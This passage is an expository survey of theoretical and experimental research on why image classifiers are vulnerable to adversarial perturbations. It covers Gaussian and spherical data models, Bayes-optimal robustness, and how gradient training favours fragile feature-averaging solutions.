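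This network reached a perfect solution when it had unlimited training data. When trained on a million points, it made no errors on 20 million test points, even though most of its coefficients were wrong. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹. Both error rates are too low to detect with any feasible amount of random testing.

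A classifier with wrong coefficients can still be this accurate because a random point spreads its length over all 500 axes, so the sum depends mostly on the average coefficient. Suppose half the coefficients are 0.5 and half are 1.1. Every one is wrong, but the average is 0.8, and the paper's normal approximation gives an error rate below 10⁻¹⁸ on each sphere. An attacker can move the point toward an axis with a wrong coefficient, which makes the sum depend less on the average and more on that coefficient.

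Gilmer and colleagues also started this network from a perfect solution and continued training. The average loss fell, but the worst-case loss rose, and after 1,000 steps the attack found errors again. The training objective therefore created a weakness that was avoidable on this data.

The effect also depended on the dimension. With 100 dimensions, the average distance to an error levelled off at about 0.7. With 10 to 90 dimensions, the attack eventually found no errors from any of its 100 starting points, although this does not prove that there were none.

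### How evenly the data must spread

The spheres result requires that the classifier make some errors and that the data be spread evenly over a high-dimensional surface. Mathematicians call the underlying effect concentration of measure. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines it using a function α(ε), the largest share of the data that can lie more than ε from a set containing at least half of the data. When data are spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, α(ε) falls exponentially as ε grows.

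Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, proved a version that allows uneven data and covers even classifiers with no ordinary errors. Their classes share a single sphere. Any classifier must then assign at least one class to no more than half of the surface. A random point from that class is either misclassified or within ε of a different answer, with probability at least

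1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(n − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the class's highest density divided by the density of evenly spread data. With 500 dimensions, ε = 0.1 and V = 1, the probability is at least 95%. With V = 20 the formula gives a negative number, so it guarantees nothing.

Pixel values lie in a cube rather than on a sphere. Shafahi and colleagues give a similar bound for the cube, but the density there can easily be enormous. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a small colour image varies over only half its range within a class, the highest density is at least 2³⁰⁷². The bound then guarantees nothing for ℓ2 budgets below about 18, a third of the cube's diagonal.

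Shafahi and colleagues also proved that adding pixels does not by itself tighten the limit. Replacing every pixel of an image with a b × b block of identical pixels multiplies the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool every classifier by b, but it multiplies the image's ℓ2 norm by b too. They conclude that the data distribution matters more than the dimension, and they call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer also depends on the attacker's strength and the chosen norm.

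Gilmer and colleagues are also cautious about extending their result to images. They think a comparable theorem might hold for Gaussian data that vary widely in enough directions, but when they tested handwritten digits, they found that robustness could improve without the error rate falling. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats the spheres bound as a warning about geometry rather than a proof that robust image classification is impossible.

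### One example or hundreds

Schmidt and colleagues point out that the spheres task has only one unknown, the radius at which to separate the classes. They conjecture that the networks struggled with it because of the type of model, since the data contain enough information to solve it. In their own Gaussian result, the data lack that information, so the limit applies to every learning algorithm.

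The argument uses the two-class Gaussian model, with a mean μ of length √d and noise σ of at most a constant times d^(1/4). The learner must estimate μ from labelled examples. A single example (x, y) can be enough for ordinary accuracy. The learner sets w = yx, which is a noisy copy of μ, and classifies a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′.

Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 6, and each coordinate of μ comes from a standard normal distribution. The noise in each coordinate of w is six times as large as the typical signal, but most of it cancels when w·μ is summed over 10,000 coordinates. Since w·μ is about 10,000 and ‖w‖₂ is about 608, the error formula for linear classifiers gives an error rate of Φ(−10,000/(6 × 608)), or about 0.3%.

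An ℓ∞ attacker gains from every weight regardless of its sign, so the noise does not cancel. The absolute weights add up to about 48,500, so a budget of 0.21 removes the entire 10,000 and raises the error to 50%. At a budget of 0.75, the classifier is wrong on practically every point. Someone who knew μ and used it as the weight vector would make practically no errors at the same budget, because the absolute values of μ's entries add up to only about 8,000.

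More examples close the gap. Averaging yx over 100 examples reduces the noise in each weight from 6 to 0.6, and the sum of absolute weights falls to about 9,300. The robust error at a budget of 0.75 is then less than 1 in 100,000.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that this need for data is general. For budgets between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, the averaging method reaches 1% robust error with a constant times ε²√d examples. With fewer than a constant times ε²√d/log d examples, no algorithm can do appreciably better than guessing on average. The two bounds differ only by the logarithm and the constants, so for a fixed budget the number of examples needed grows roughly as √d, while a single example still suffices for ordinary accuracy.

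The proof considers what the best possible learner could know. Before seeing any data, the learner believes that μ comes from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the learner's best estimate of μ is

m = n/(σ² + n) × (the average of yx).

Given what the learner knows, a new positive point comes from a Gaussian centred at m, and a new negative point comes from one centred at −m with the same spread. The attacker subtracts m from every positive point and adds m to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred at zero, so the learner cannot tell them apart, and every classifier is wrong half the time on average.

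The attack is within the budget if no coordinate of m exceeds ε in absolute value. With few examples this is usually true, because the factor n/(σ² + n) shrinks the estimate toward zero. In the example with σ = 6 and one training point, the coordinates of m have a standard deviation of 0.16, and there is a 95% probability that all 10,000 lie between −0.75 and 0.75. Any learning algorithm therefore has an expected robust error of at least 47% at ε = 0.75.

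These perturbations produce true adversarial examples. In the one-example case, a typical positive point starts about 100 units from the midpoint between the classes, and subtracting m moves it only about 2.7 units along μ. Anyone who knew the density would still classify it correctly with near certainty. The attacker needs only the training examples, and the same perturbation works against every algorithm trained on them. Similarly, an adversarial example made for one image classifier often fools another.

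### When rounding removes the gap

Schmidt and colleagues also studied data in which every coordinate is either −1 or +1. Each class has a pattern of d such values, and the two patterns are opposites. A data point copies each value of its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ and flips it otherwise. When τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), a single example is again enough to train a classifier with at most 1% ordinary error.

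Linear classifiers need many more examples to be robust on this data, on the order of √d (up to a logarithm) when the budget is comparable to τ. Rounding every coordinate to −1 or +1 according to its sign before classifying removes this requirement. An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget below 1 cannot change any sign, so rounding restores the original input exactly, and the classifier learned from one example has the same error with and without an attack.

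Rounding does not help with Gaussian data, because the coordinates vary continuously and a small shift looks like ordinary noise. Ordinary accuracy requires about the same number of examples for both kinds of data, but robustness requires very different numbers. How easily a classifier learns a new kind of data is therefore a poor guide to how many examples it will need for robustness.

The Gaussian lower bound also assumes that the learner starts with no useful knowledge of μ. Schmidt and colleagues note that an algorithm for images might have such knowledge, some of it built into the architecture of convolutional networks. They also say that real images may have much less noise than their model, which would make robust learning easier. They found that thresholding helped on handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

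### Many weak signals and one strong one

The limit that Schmidt and colleagues found disappears with unlimited data. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution on which accuracy and robustness conflict even for someone who knows the density exactly.

The earlier example has 10,000 weak coordinates, each with mean 0.03 times the label and σ = 1. We can add one strong coordinate that equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 95% and the opposite value otherwise. A classifier that sums the weak coordinates is right 99.87% of the time, compared with 95% for one that uses only the strong coordinate.

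An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak coordinate from 0.03 to −0.03, so that the weak coordinates have the same distribution as in the other class. The first classifier's accuracy falls from 99.87% to 0.13%. The second classifier's accuracy stays at 95%, because changing a value from 1 to 0.94 does not change its sign.

A classifier cannot combine the advantages of both. If the strong coordinate is right with probability p and the classifier's ordinary error is at most δ, then its robust accuracy is at most

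pδ / (1 − p).

For p = 95%, this is 19 times δ, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% ordinary accuracy has at most 76%.

The proof depends on inputs where the strong coordinate points to one class and the weak ones come from the other class's distribution. These make up 5% of inputs without an attack, when the weak coordinates are right, and 95% after the attack, when the strong coordinate is right. The classifier can't tell these two cases apart. If it follows the strong coordinate instead of the weak ones on a share s of these inputs, its ordinary accuracy falls by 5% × s and its robust accuracy rises by 95% × s, which gives the factor of 19. On the remaining inputs, both kinds of coordinate point to the same class, and predicting the other class lowers ordinary accuracy by 19 times as much as it raises robust accuracy.

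Tsipras and colleagues also show that the training method determines whether a classifier ends up with higher ordinary accuracy or higher robust accuracy. When the weak signals are slightly stronger than in this example, a support vector machine (a linear classifier) trained in the ordinary way reaches more than 99% ordinary accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy. With adversarial training, it does not use the weak coordinates and reaches 95% on both.

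This conflict exists because the strong coordinate is wrong 5% of the time and only fragile signals can correct it. If it were always right, a classifier could use it alone and make no errors of either kind. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assume no classifier is both robust and more than 99% accurate on their data. Many researchers assume the opposite about photographs, since people seem to recognise them reliably. Tsipras and colleagues respond that people score lower than machines on some image benchmarks, possibly because machines use brittle features that people ignore.

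### Attacks that respect the true class

The attack in this example changes the class to which the input most probably belongs, unlike the attack on the Gaussian learner. Before the attack, the weak coordinates of a typical positive point contribute 18 to the log-odds in favour of the positive class, and the strong coordinate adds about 3. After the attack, the weak coordinates contribute −18, so the total is about −15, which means odds of about 3 million to 1 that the input belongs to the negative class.

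If the density defines the true label, the attacker has turned a positive input into a negative one, and the accurate classifier responds correctly. The input counts as an adversarial example only if something else defines the label, such as a person who looks at the strong coordinate and cannot see the weak ones. This describes photographs reasonably well, because human judgement defines their labels. But it means that the trade-off arises partly because people don't use some of the signals that are predictive in the data.

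In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025) remove this ambiguity by allowing only perturbations that leave the true odds unchanged. When the true rule is linear with weights w*, these perturbations must be perpendicular to w*. An attacker can then exploit only the component of the classifier's weights that is perpendicular to w*, so a classifier perfectly aligned with w* is not vulnerable to these attacks.

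Even a small misalignment matters in high dimensions, though. For example, a classifier might receive Gaussian inputs with equal spread in all 10,000 dimensions and have weights whose correlation with the true ones is 0.99. If the attacker's ℓ2 budget is a tenth of a typical input's length, then by Vilucchio and colleagues' formula the attacker can change the classifier's answer on about 84% of inputs without affecting the true odds. With a correlation of 0.9, this rises to more than 99.99%. The limit on robustness here comes from how well the learner can recover the true weights, as it does for Schmidt and colleagues, and more data can raise it.

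### Two ways to measure a small change

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues extended the idea of fragile signals into a general account of adversarial examples. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation. Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, so a classifier learns the fragile ones too.

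"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" uses a Gaussian model with two classes, whose means are μ and −μ. They share a covariance matrix Σ, so the spread can differ between directions. The learner estimates μ and Σ from data and classifies x by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. Suppose x has two independent coordinates. In the class with mean μ, the first has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, and the second has mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.02. The second separates the classes better, because its mean is five standard deviations from zero rather than two. The classifier therefore gives it a weight of 0.1/0.02² = 250, compared with 1/0.5² = 4 for the first. But changing the second coordinate by only 0.2 moves it from the mean of one class to the mean of the other.

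For this classifier, the size of a change depends on how many standard deviations it covers. For an ℓ2 attacker, only its length counts. Ilyas and colleagues prove that the weakness comes from the mismatch between these two measures. They give the attacker a penalty C per unit of perturbation instead of a fixed budget, and measure the damage as the increase in the model's loss. Each direction with variance σ² then contributes

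(Cσ² / (Cσ² − 1))² − 1.

With C = 1 and two directions of variance 10, the total damage is 0.47. If the variances are 18 and 2 instead, the total spread is the same but the damage rises to 3.12, nearly all of it from the narrow direction. For a given total spread, the damage is smallest when all directions have equal variance.

Robust training in this model leaves the estimated mean unchanged but increases the estimated variances, with the largest proportional increases in the narrow directions, where variance is small. At one attack strength, the formula raises a variance of 2 to 3.7 but a variance of 18 only to 19.9. Like Kumano's robust optimum, the classifier then relies less on the narrow directions, even though they are informative.

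All of this matters little for photographs unless they contain features that are useful but fragile. Ilyas and colleagues tested for such features in CIFAR-10. They altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and relabelled the image as that class. Almost all the new labels looked wrong to a person. A new network trained only on these images still classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for normal training.

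In a stricter version, the new label depended on the original class, so every dog, for example, was relabelled as the same other animal. Any network that learned the visible features would then misclassify the test images. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the small perturbations must have carried real information about the classes. This is the best evidence that photographs share the property that the Gaussian trade-offs depend on.

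It does not show that all adversarial examples arise this way. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples from which a network cannot learn anything useful about the classes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network's weights.

The presence of fragile features also does not prove that robustness must reduce accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution, similar to their Gaussian one, on which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Ordinary training on that data finds an accurate classifier that is not robust, and only robust training finds the one that is both. They also doubt that concentration of measure alone can explain why image classifiers are vulnerable, because adversarial training produces reasonably robust classifiers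 on standard image datasets.

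## The case that training, not data, causes the weakness

Knowing the density of the data can also help us rule out the data as the cause of a failure. If the best classifier for a distribution is both accurate and robust, but a network trained on samples from it is accurate and fragile, then the fragility must come from the network's design or its training. The concentric spheres were one such case, but they are unlike photographs. In *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, Richardson and Weiss (2021) argue that such toy data are a poor test for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which are designed for images. They also argue that an accurate and robust classifier may not exist for real photographs. They therefore built datasets that look like photographs but have a known density.

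### Faces and digits with a formula

Richardson and Weiss started from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as "smiling", and from the handwritten digits of MNIST. To the images of each class they fitted a mixture of factor analysers. A factor analyser is a Gaussian that generates an image x in three parts:

x = μ + Az + η

Here μ is an average image, z is a list of independent standard normal numbers (ten for faces, six for digits), and the matrix A turns those numbers into changes across the whole image. η is independent noise in every pixel with standard deviation σ. The covariance is therefore AAᵀ + σ²I, where AAᵀ has low rank. When σ is small, images from one component lie close to a flat surface with ten dimensions for faces and six for digits. No single flat surface can fit the curved set of all smiling faces, so each class gets many components,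 one for every thousand photographs in CelebA and 25 for each digit.

Richardson and Weiss then drew new training and test images from the fitted mixtures. This gave 12 datasets of faces, one per attribute, and three of digit pairs (0 and 6, 2 and 7, 4 and 5). The samples are somewhat blurry but recognisable. To check their realism, Richardson and Weiss trained CNNs on the artificial faces and tested them on real photographs. Averaged over five attributes, these CNNs were about five percentage points less accurate than CNNs trained on real photographs.

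### How far the best boundary is from the data

Richardson and Weiss's simplest theorem covers the two-class Gaussian model. If the class means are a distance L apart and σ is much smaller than L, almost every point is about L/2 from the best boundary, regardless of the number of coordinates. Shi and Ding's standard for robustness grows stricter as the dimension increases, but Richardson and Weiss judge a perturbation by whether a viewer can see it.

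For mixtures of factor analysers, let L be the shortest distance between any surface of one class and any surface of the other. As σ shrinks to zero, the optimal classifier withstands every ℓ2 perturbation shorter than L/2, at almost every point. The proof uses the log-density of a point under one component, which contains the squared distance to that component's surface, multiplied by −1/(2σ²), plus terms for the position on the surface and the component's overall spread. With σ = 0.01 the multiplier is −5,000, so the distance dominates and the optimal rule picks the class with the nearest surface. In the limit, a point from the first class lies on one of that class's surfaces and at least L from any surface of the second. A perturbation of length r changes each distance by at most r, so it cannot reverse the comparison until r reaches L/2.

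The theorem assumes that σ is the same in every component, that the surfaces have equal spreads (the matrices A share their singular values), and that the components within a class are well separated. The real datasets only approximate these conditions. Still, for the male and female faces, the average distance from an image to the nearest surface of the other class was 6.2, and the average perturbation needed to change the optimal classifier's answer was 3.3, about half that distance, as the theorem predicts.

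Unequal noise removes this protection. Suppose two one-dimensional classes are both centred at zero, the first with standard deviation 0.01 and the second with 0.5. The first class has the higher density only within 0.028 of zero, so moving one of its points by 0.03 is nearly always enough to make the second class more probable. Richardson and Weiss prove more generally that if one class's variance in some direction shrinks to zero while the other class varies in all directions, almost every point of the first class ends up arbitrarily close to the optimal boundary. The same holds for mixtures if every component of one class has such a broad counterpart in the other. Richardson and Weiss also prove a similar result for non-Gaussian features with a finite number of levels, where changing one feature by one level can be enough to cross the boundary.

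Each dataset has two versions, made to test these predictions. In the symmetric version, σ is 0.01 in every component. The asymmetric version adds a broad component with σ = 0.5 to each class, centred near the average image. The perturbation needed to change the optimal classifier's answer on "Smiling" averaged 3.1 in the symmetric version and 0.8 in the asymmetric one. On the dataset of digits 0 and 6, the average was 3.0 in the symmetric version and 0.5 in the asymmetric one. On the faces, perturbations averaging less than 1.5 are almost invisible, while those around 3 visibly change the face.

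The asymmetric datasets support the view that data can make even the best classifier fragile. As in Tsipras and colleagues' example, the perturbed image is more probable under the other class, even though a viewer sees the same face. The symmetric datasets rule out that explanation, so Richardson and Weiss used them to test whether training causes fragility.

### Four classifiers on the same images

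They trained a CNN and two kinds of support vector machine (SVM) on each symmetric dataset. A linear SVM is trained to maximize the gap between a flat boundary and the training points. An RBF SVM scores an image by its similarity to selected training images. This similarity falls with distance, so the boundary can curve. For five of the 15 datasets, the table gives the mean ℓ2 length of the perturbations that changed each classifier's answer.

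| Dataset | Optimal | CNN | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The CNN classified between 98% and 100% of unaltered images correctly, yet on all 15 datasets it was easier to fool than the optimal classifier. For faces, the perturbations needed to fool the optimal classifier were almost four times as large as those needed to fool the CNN. For digits, they were about 1.5 times as large. The linear SVM was even easier to fool than the CNN. It maximises a margin, but only among flat boundaries, and the optimal boundary is curved.

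Richardson and Weiss tested whether the CNN simply lacked data, as the result of Schmidt and colleagues would suggest. They trained it on up to a million generated images, but it did not become significantly more robust. Adding layers or using more filters per layer did not make it significantly more robust either. They also tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training with a setting that balances accuracy against robustness. The only value of this setting that produced a robust CNN made it considerably less accurate than the optimal classifier, although on these data a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy.

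The flatness of the data may partly explain the weakness. Gradient descent changes a first-layer neuron's weights only along directions in which the training images have a nonzero component. If all the images lie in one flat subspace, the components of the weights perpendicular to it keep their random starting values, which an attacker can exploit. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) shows that small perturbations perpendicular to the subspace can fool trained two-layer networks, and that smaller starting weights or an ℓ2 penalty on the weights protect against them. The artificial faces come from many surfaces rather than one, but each surface is nearly flat. Richardson and Weiss kept the library's default settings for the CNN, except for its size and training length, so it's unclear how much smaller starting weights would have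 helped.

### Was the attack on the RBF SVM strong enough?

Richardson and Weiss attacked the CNN with the Carlini–Wagner method, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. For the SVMs and the optimal classifier, they used a simpler attack that takes fixed-size steps along the gradient until the answer changes. Neither attack limited the size of the perturbation. Without a limit, there is always a perturbation that changes the answer, because the image can be turned into a correctly classified one from the other class. An attack therefore fails only if its search doesn't find such a perturbation.

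The search did fail on the RBF SVM. On the artificial "Eyeglasses" images, the attack cut the SVM's accuracy from 100% to 22%, so it failed to change the answer on 22% of the images. On the real "Eyeglasses" photographs, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 32.3%. Changing every answer would have reduced it to 3.7%, the original error rate, so the attack failed on at least 28.6% of the photographs. The CNN's accuracy after the attack always equalled its original error rate, as it would if the attack changed every answer.

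The reported means count only successful attacks. If the images on which the attack failed needed larger perturbations, the RBF SVM is more robust than 2.23 suggests. But a search that gets stuck on some images may also find needlessly large perturbations for others, and then 2.23 is too high. This is plausible because, at points far from all the training images, every similarity in an RBF SVM is close to zero and so is the gradient, which gives a gradient attack little to follow. Richardson and Weiss repeated some of the experiments with the Carlini–Wagner attack and got perturbations of similar length. This is some reassurance, though that attack also follows gradients. A check with planted adversarial examples, like that of Zimmermann and colleagues, would have been more convincing.

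Any successful attack proves that the CNN is fragile, and the theorem gives independent grounds for believing that the optimal classifier is robust. The SVM is needed only to support the claim that one can learn a robust classifier from the same finite set of images. It does not quite match the optimal classifier, though, since its accuracy on the artificial faces ranged from 86% to 100%.

### The same comparison on photographs

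The ranking was the same on real images from five CelebA attributes and ten pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. The linear SVM and the CNN were fragile, and the RBF SVM was more robust. However, the RBF SVM was less accurate than the CNN, by an average of 7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.3 to 5 points on the CelebA attributes.

If the data forced a trade-off between robustness and accuracy, we would also expect a more robust classifier to be less accurate. Without the density of the photographs, nobody can say whether a better classifier would have avoided the loss of accuracy, so this comparison can't show whether training or the data is responsible. Richardson and Weiss acknowledge that real photographs may contain asymmetries and that they searched only minimally for good SVM settings. In the artificial images, they created the symmetry themselves by setting σ to 0.01 everywhere. Their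 experiments are strong evidence that CNN training can miss a robust classifier when one exists, but much weaker evidence that one exists for photographs.

### Sixteen clusters and two rules

Theorists have explained why training would miss a robust classifier for a simpler distribution, in which each class consists of several well-separated Gaussian clusters. There are k clusters, half of them positive and half negative, and their centres μ₁, …, μₖ all have length R and are perpendicular to one another.

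One rule adds up the products of x with the positive centres and subtracts those with the negative centres. It depends only on the average centre of each class. Its weight vector is w = Σ yⱼμⱼ, and because the centres are perpendicular, ‖w‖₂ = R√k. A point at the centre μ₁ of a positive cluster gets a score of w·μ₁ = R². Its distance from the boundary is therefore

R² / (R√k) = R/√k.

Another rule finds the centre nearest to x and outputs that cluster's label. The centres are perpendicular vectors of length R, so they are R√2 apart, and the boundary between two clusters of opposite classes lies R/√2 from each centre. No classifier can protect both clusters beyond this distance, because an attacker can move points from either one to the midpoint. The two rules are equally robust with two clusters, but as k grows the averaging rule becomes steadily less robust while the nearest-centre rule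 stays the same.

With 10,000 coordinates, σ = 1, R = 100 and 16 clusters, both rules make almost no errors on unperturbed points. Averaging puts the boundary 25 from a typical point, although 70.7 is attainable. To fool the averaging rule, the attacker shifts a positive point by 6.25 away from each of the eight positive centres and by 6.25 toward each of the eight negative ones, for a total length of 6.25 × √16 = 25. The point's position along its own centre falls from 100 to 93.75, but the other seven positive centres contribute −6.25 each, so the positive total is 50. The negative total is also 50, and the scores tie. The point is still far closer to its own cluster than to any other, so its true class is still clear from the density.

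A small network can avoid this weakness. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, construct one with a single ReLU neuron per cluster. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for negative inputs, and each one here has a threshold that keeps it off unless the point lies far enough in the direction of its cluster's centre. In the example with 16 clusters, the threshold is 50, so the attacker's shifts of 6.25 do not switch on any new neuron, and no perturbation shorter than about 50 can change the answer.

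### Why training arrives at the average

Frei and colleagues prove that training does not lead to this robust network. They study two-layer ReLU networks under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier theorems show that once the training loss is low enough, the weights converge in direction to a point that meets the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training point a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Every network that meets these conditions is accurate on new data, but a perturbation of length order √(d/k) changes its answer on nearly all inputs. Since the centres in their model have length √d, this is R/√k up to a constant. The perturbation points along Σ yⱼμⱼ, as in the example, and is the same up to sign for every input and every such network. Making the network wider does not help. *Gradient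 Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) had already shown a similar bias, but only for perturbations of the training points.

A short calculation suggests why small weights favour averaging. Ignoring noise and thresholds, a network with one neuron per class can give every centre a score of 1 with squared weights that add up to 2√(2k)/R. A network with one neuron per cluster needs 2k/R, which is 2.8 times as much when there are 16 clusters. Training in this setting favours a large score relative to the size of the weights, which is not the same as a large distance from each point to the boundary. The theorem does not depend on this comparison, because it also covers networks that meet the first-order conditions without having the smallest weights.

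The theorem applies only to data with very little noise. In 10,000 dimensions with perpendicular centres, its noise condition fails at σ = 1 for any number of clusters. At σ = 0.01, it holds for up to 26 clusters.

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, explain how training produces the averaging. When the starting weights are tiny, neurons first change direction and only later grow. Early on, all the positive clusters that activate a given positive neuron pull it with equal strength, so it turns toward their average. They conjectured the final outcome and supported the conjecture with experiments on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions.

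In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that after a finite number of steps of ordinary gradient descent, every neuron's weights come close to a multiple of the average of its class's cluster centres. The proof requires tiny starting weights, a fixed second layer, and a number of dimensions that grows at least as fast as k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. The behaviour seems to occur under weaker conditions too, because they also observed it with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions.

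Even when training leads to the most robust boundary, it may take far too long. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) studied nearly the smallest possible case, a network with two ReLU neurons trained on two points, −1 and +1. Gradient descent converges to the best boundary, at 0, but for almost every starting point the remaining distance shrinks only like 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps. If the boundary is 0.1 away after a thousand steps, reaching 0.05 takes about a million and reaching 0.025 about a trillion. Richardson and Weiss had mentioned slow convergence as a possible obstacle for their CNNs, and training those CNNs for longer did not help.

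### Changing the neurons or the labels

If averaging is the problem, a different training set-up should fix it without adversarial examples. Min and Vidal changed the activation function. Their "polynomial ReLU" raises a neuron's output to a power p and rescales it, so that how strongly a cluster pulls on the neuron's weights during training depends on the angle between them. If the cosine of that angle is 0.6 for one cluster and 0.3 for another, both pull equally on an ordinary ReLU neuron. With p = 3, the first cluster pulls four times as hard as the second, and the neuron tends to align with it.

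In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) prove that for p above 2, gradient flow finds a classifier that withstands perturbations close to the maximum of R/√2. In their experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a polynomial ReLU network came close to this maximum. An ordinary ReLU network, a four-layer network, a network with tanh units and logistic regression all fell well short, although they learned from the same kind of data. The proof assumes small noise and starting weights that already lean clearly toward particular clusters. Random starting weights do not meet the second condition, but they worked in the experiments.

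Li and colleagues instead changed the labels, training a network to predict the cluster rather than the class and then merging its predictions into two classes. Under the same assumptions as before, they prove that each neuron learns a single cluster centre and that the merged classifier is robust to perturbations proportional to √d, which is the best possible up to a constant. The finer labels alone do not guarantee this robustness. Li and colleagues also construct a fragile network that identifies every cluster correctly, but gradient descent does not converge to it.

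To try this on photographs, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A CNN trained on all ten labels, with its predictions merged afterwards, was more robust than one trained on the two groups. Grouping MNIST digits into odd and even gave the same result. But finer labels only reduced the weakness, because a CNN trained on all ten labels is an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the kind that Ilyas and colleagues fooled with slight changes to the training images.

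Polynomial ReLU networks were also more robust than ordinary ones when telling odd from even digits and when sorting Caltech256 photographs into ten groups using features from a pretrained network. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) also uses pretrained networks, looking for Gaussian clusters in their features rather than in the pixels.

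On the digits, however, the neurons did not learn individual digits, although the theory suggests they would. The polynomial networks were also more robust at the standard task of naming all ten digits, where the labels already separate the theory's clusters. Min and Vidal suspect that these networks keep more of the variety among images of one class, but have not proved it.

The averaging formula doesn't fit the CNNs of Richardson and Weiss well either. Their digit datasets have 50 components, so averaging would put the boundary five times closer than necessary, but the CNN's boundary was only about 1.5 times closer. The formula is a rough guide at best here, because the components are surfaces that need not be perpendicular. Still, a gap that large suggests that their CNN did something other than average all the clusters in each class.

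## The case against drawing conclusions from Gaussian data

Theorists prove results for simple classifiers on Gaussian data partly because they hope the results will also hold for photographs. Hayes (2020), in *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data*, describes one that does not. A linear classifier on Gaussian data can reach nearly the best possible ordinary accuracy even when the attacker's budget during training is large enough to make every example look as if it belongs to the other class. An image network trained with a comparably extreme budget learns nothing. Hayes concludes that researchers should be cautious about Gaussian models in general.

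### How one weight moves

Hayes uses the two-class Gaussian model with positive means, an ℓ∞ attacker and a linear loss, −yθ·x, where θ is the vector of weights. This loss is the negative of the classifier's score for the correct class. The loss is a natural target for criticism because theorists use it often. For example, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) uses it to prove that more training data can harm robust classifiers.

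The attacker can lower the score by up to ε‖θ‖₁, so the loss under attack is

−yθ·x + ε‖θ‖₁.

Gradient descent moves each weight against the slope of this loss. With a step size η, the update for one weight is

new θ = θ + η(yx − ε·sign(θ)).

The average of yx is μ, so if ε is smaller than μ, a positive weight grows on average at every step, and training goes well. If ε is larger than μ, a positive weight shrinks by η(ε − μ) per step on average, while a negative weight rises by η(ε + μ). The weight then moves back and forth across zero, rising faster than it falls.

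In Hayes's example, μ = 1, ε = 1.5 and η = 0.5. A positive weight falls by 0.25 per step and a negative one rises by 1.25. Starting from a tiny positive value r, the weight goes to r − 0.25, then r + 1, r + 0.75, r + 0.5, r + 0.25 and back to r. It is positive in five of every six steps, so someone who stops training at a random step will probably get a classifier whose weight has the correct sign.

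The same rule gives the share for any budget above μ. Over a long run the rises and falls must cancel, so if the weight is positive for a share p of the steps, p(ε − μ) = (1 − p)(ε + μ), and

p = ½(1 + μ/ε).

This gives 5/6 for ε = 1.5 but only 52.5% for ε = 20.

Hayes describes the attacked data as almost entirely mislabelled, but this is true only while the classifier's weight is positive. With ε = 20, the attacker then moves the positive class from +1 to −19. When the weight is negative, the attacker moves the positive class to +21 instead, which makes the labels look more clearly right. The classifier learns from these steps.

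### Accuracy at twenty times the mean

Hayes first ran this in one dimension with μ = 1, σ = 1, a step size of 0.001 and 100,000 steps, each on a newly drawn point. For every budget ε up to 20, the weight was positive more often than negative with both the linear loss and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. With the linear loss, test accuracy was 84.12% at ε = 0 and 84.06% at ε = 20, compared with a maximum possible accuracy of 84.13%.

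These two accuracies are less impressive than they look. In one dimension, a linear classifier without an intercept is right either 84.13% of the time, if its weight is positive, or 15.87% of the time, if its weight is negative. The 84.06% must therefore have been measured when the weight was positive, and its difference from 84.12% is well within the sampling error of a test on 100,000 points. Averaged over random stopping times, accuracy at ε = 20 would be about 52%. Hayes does acknowledge that the chance of ending with an accurate classifier falls as the budget grows.

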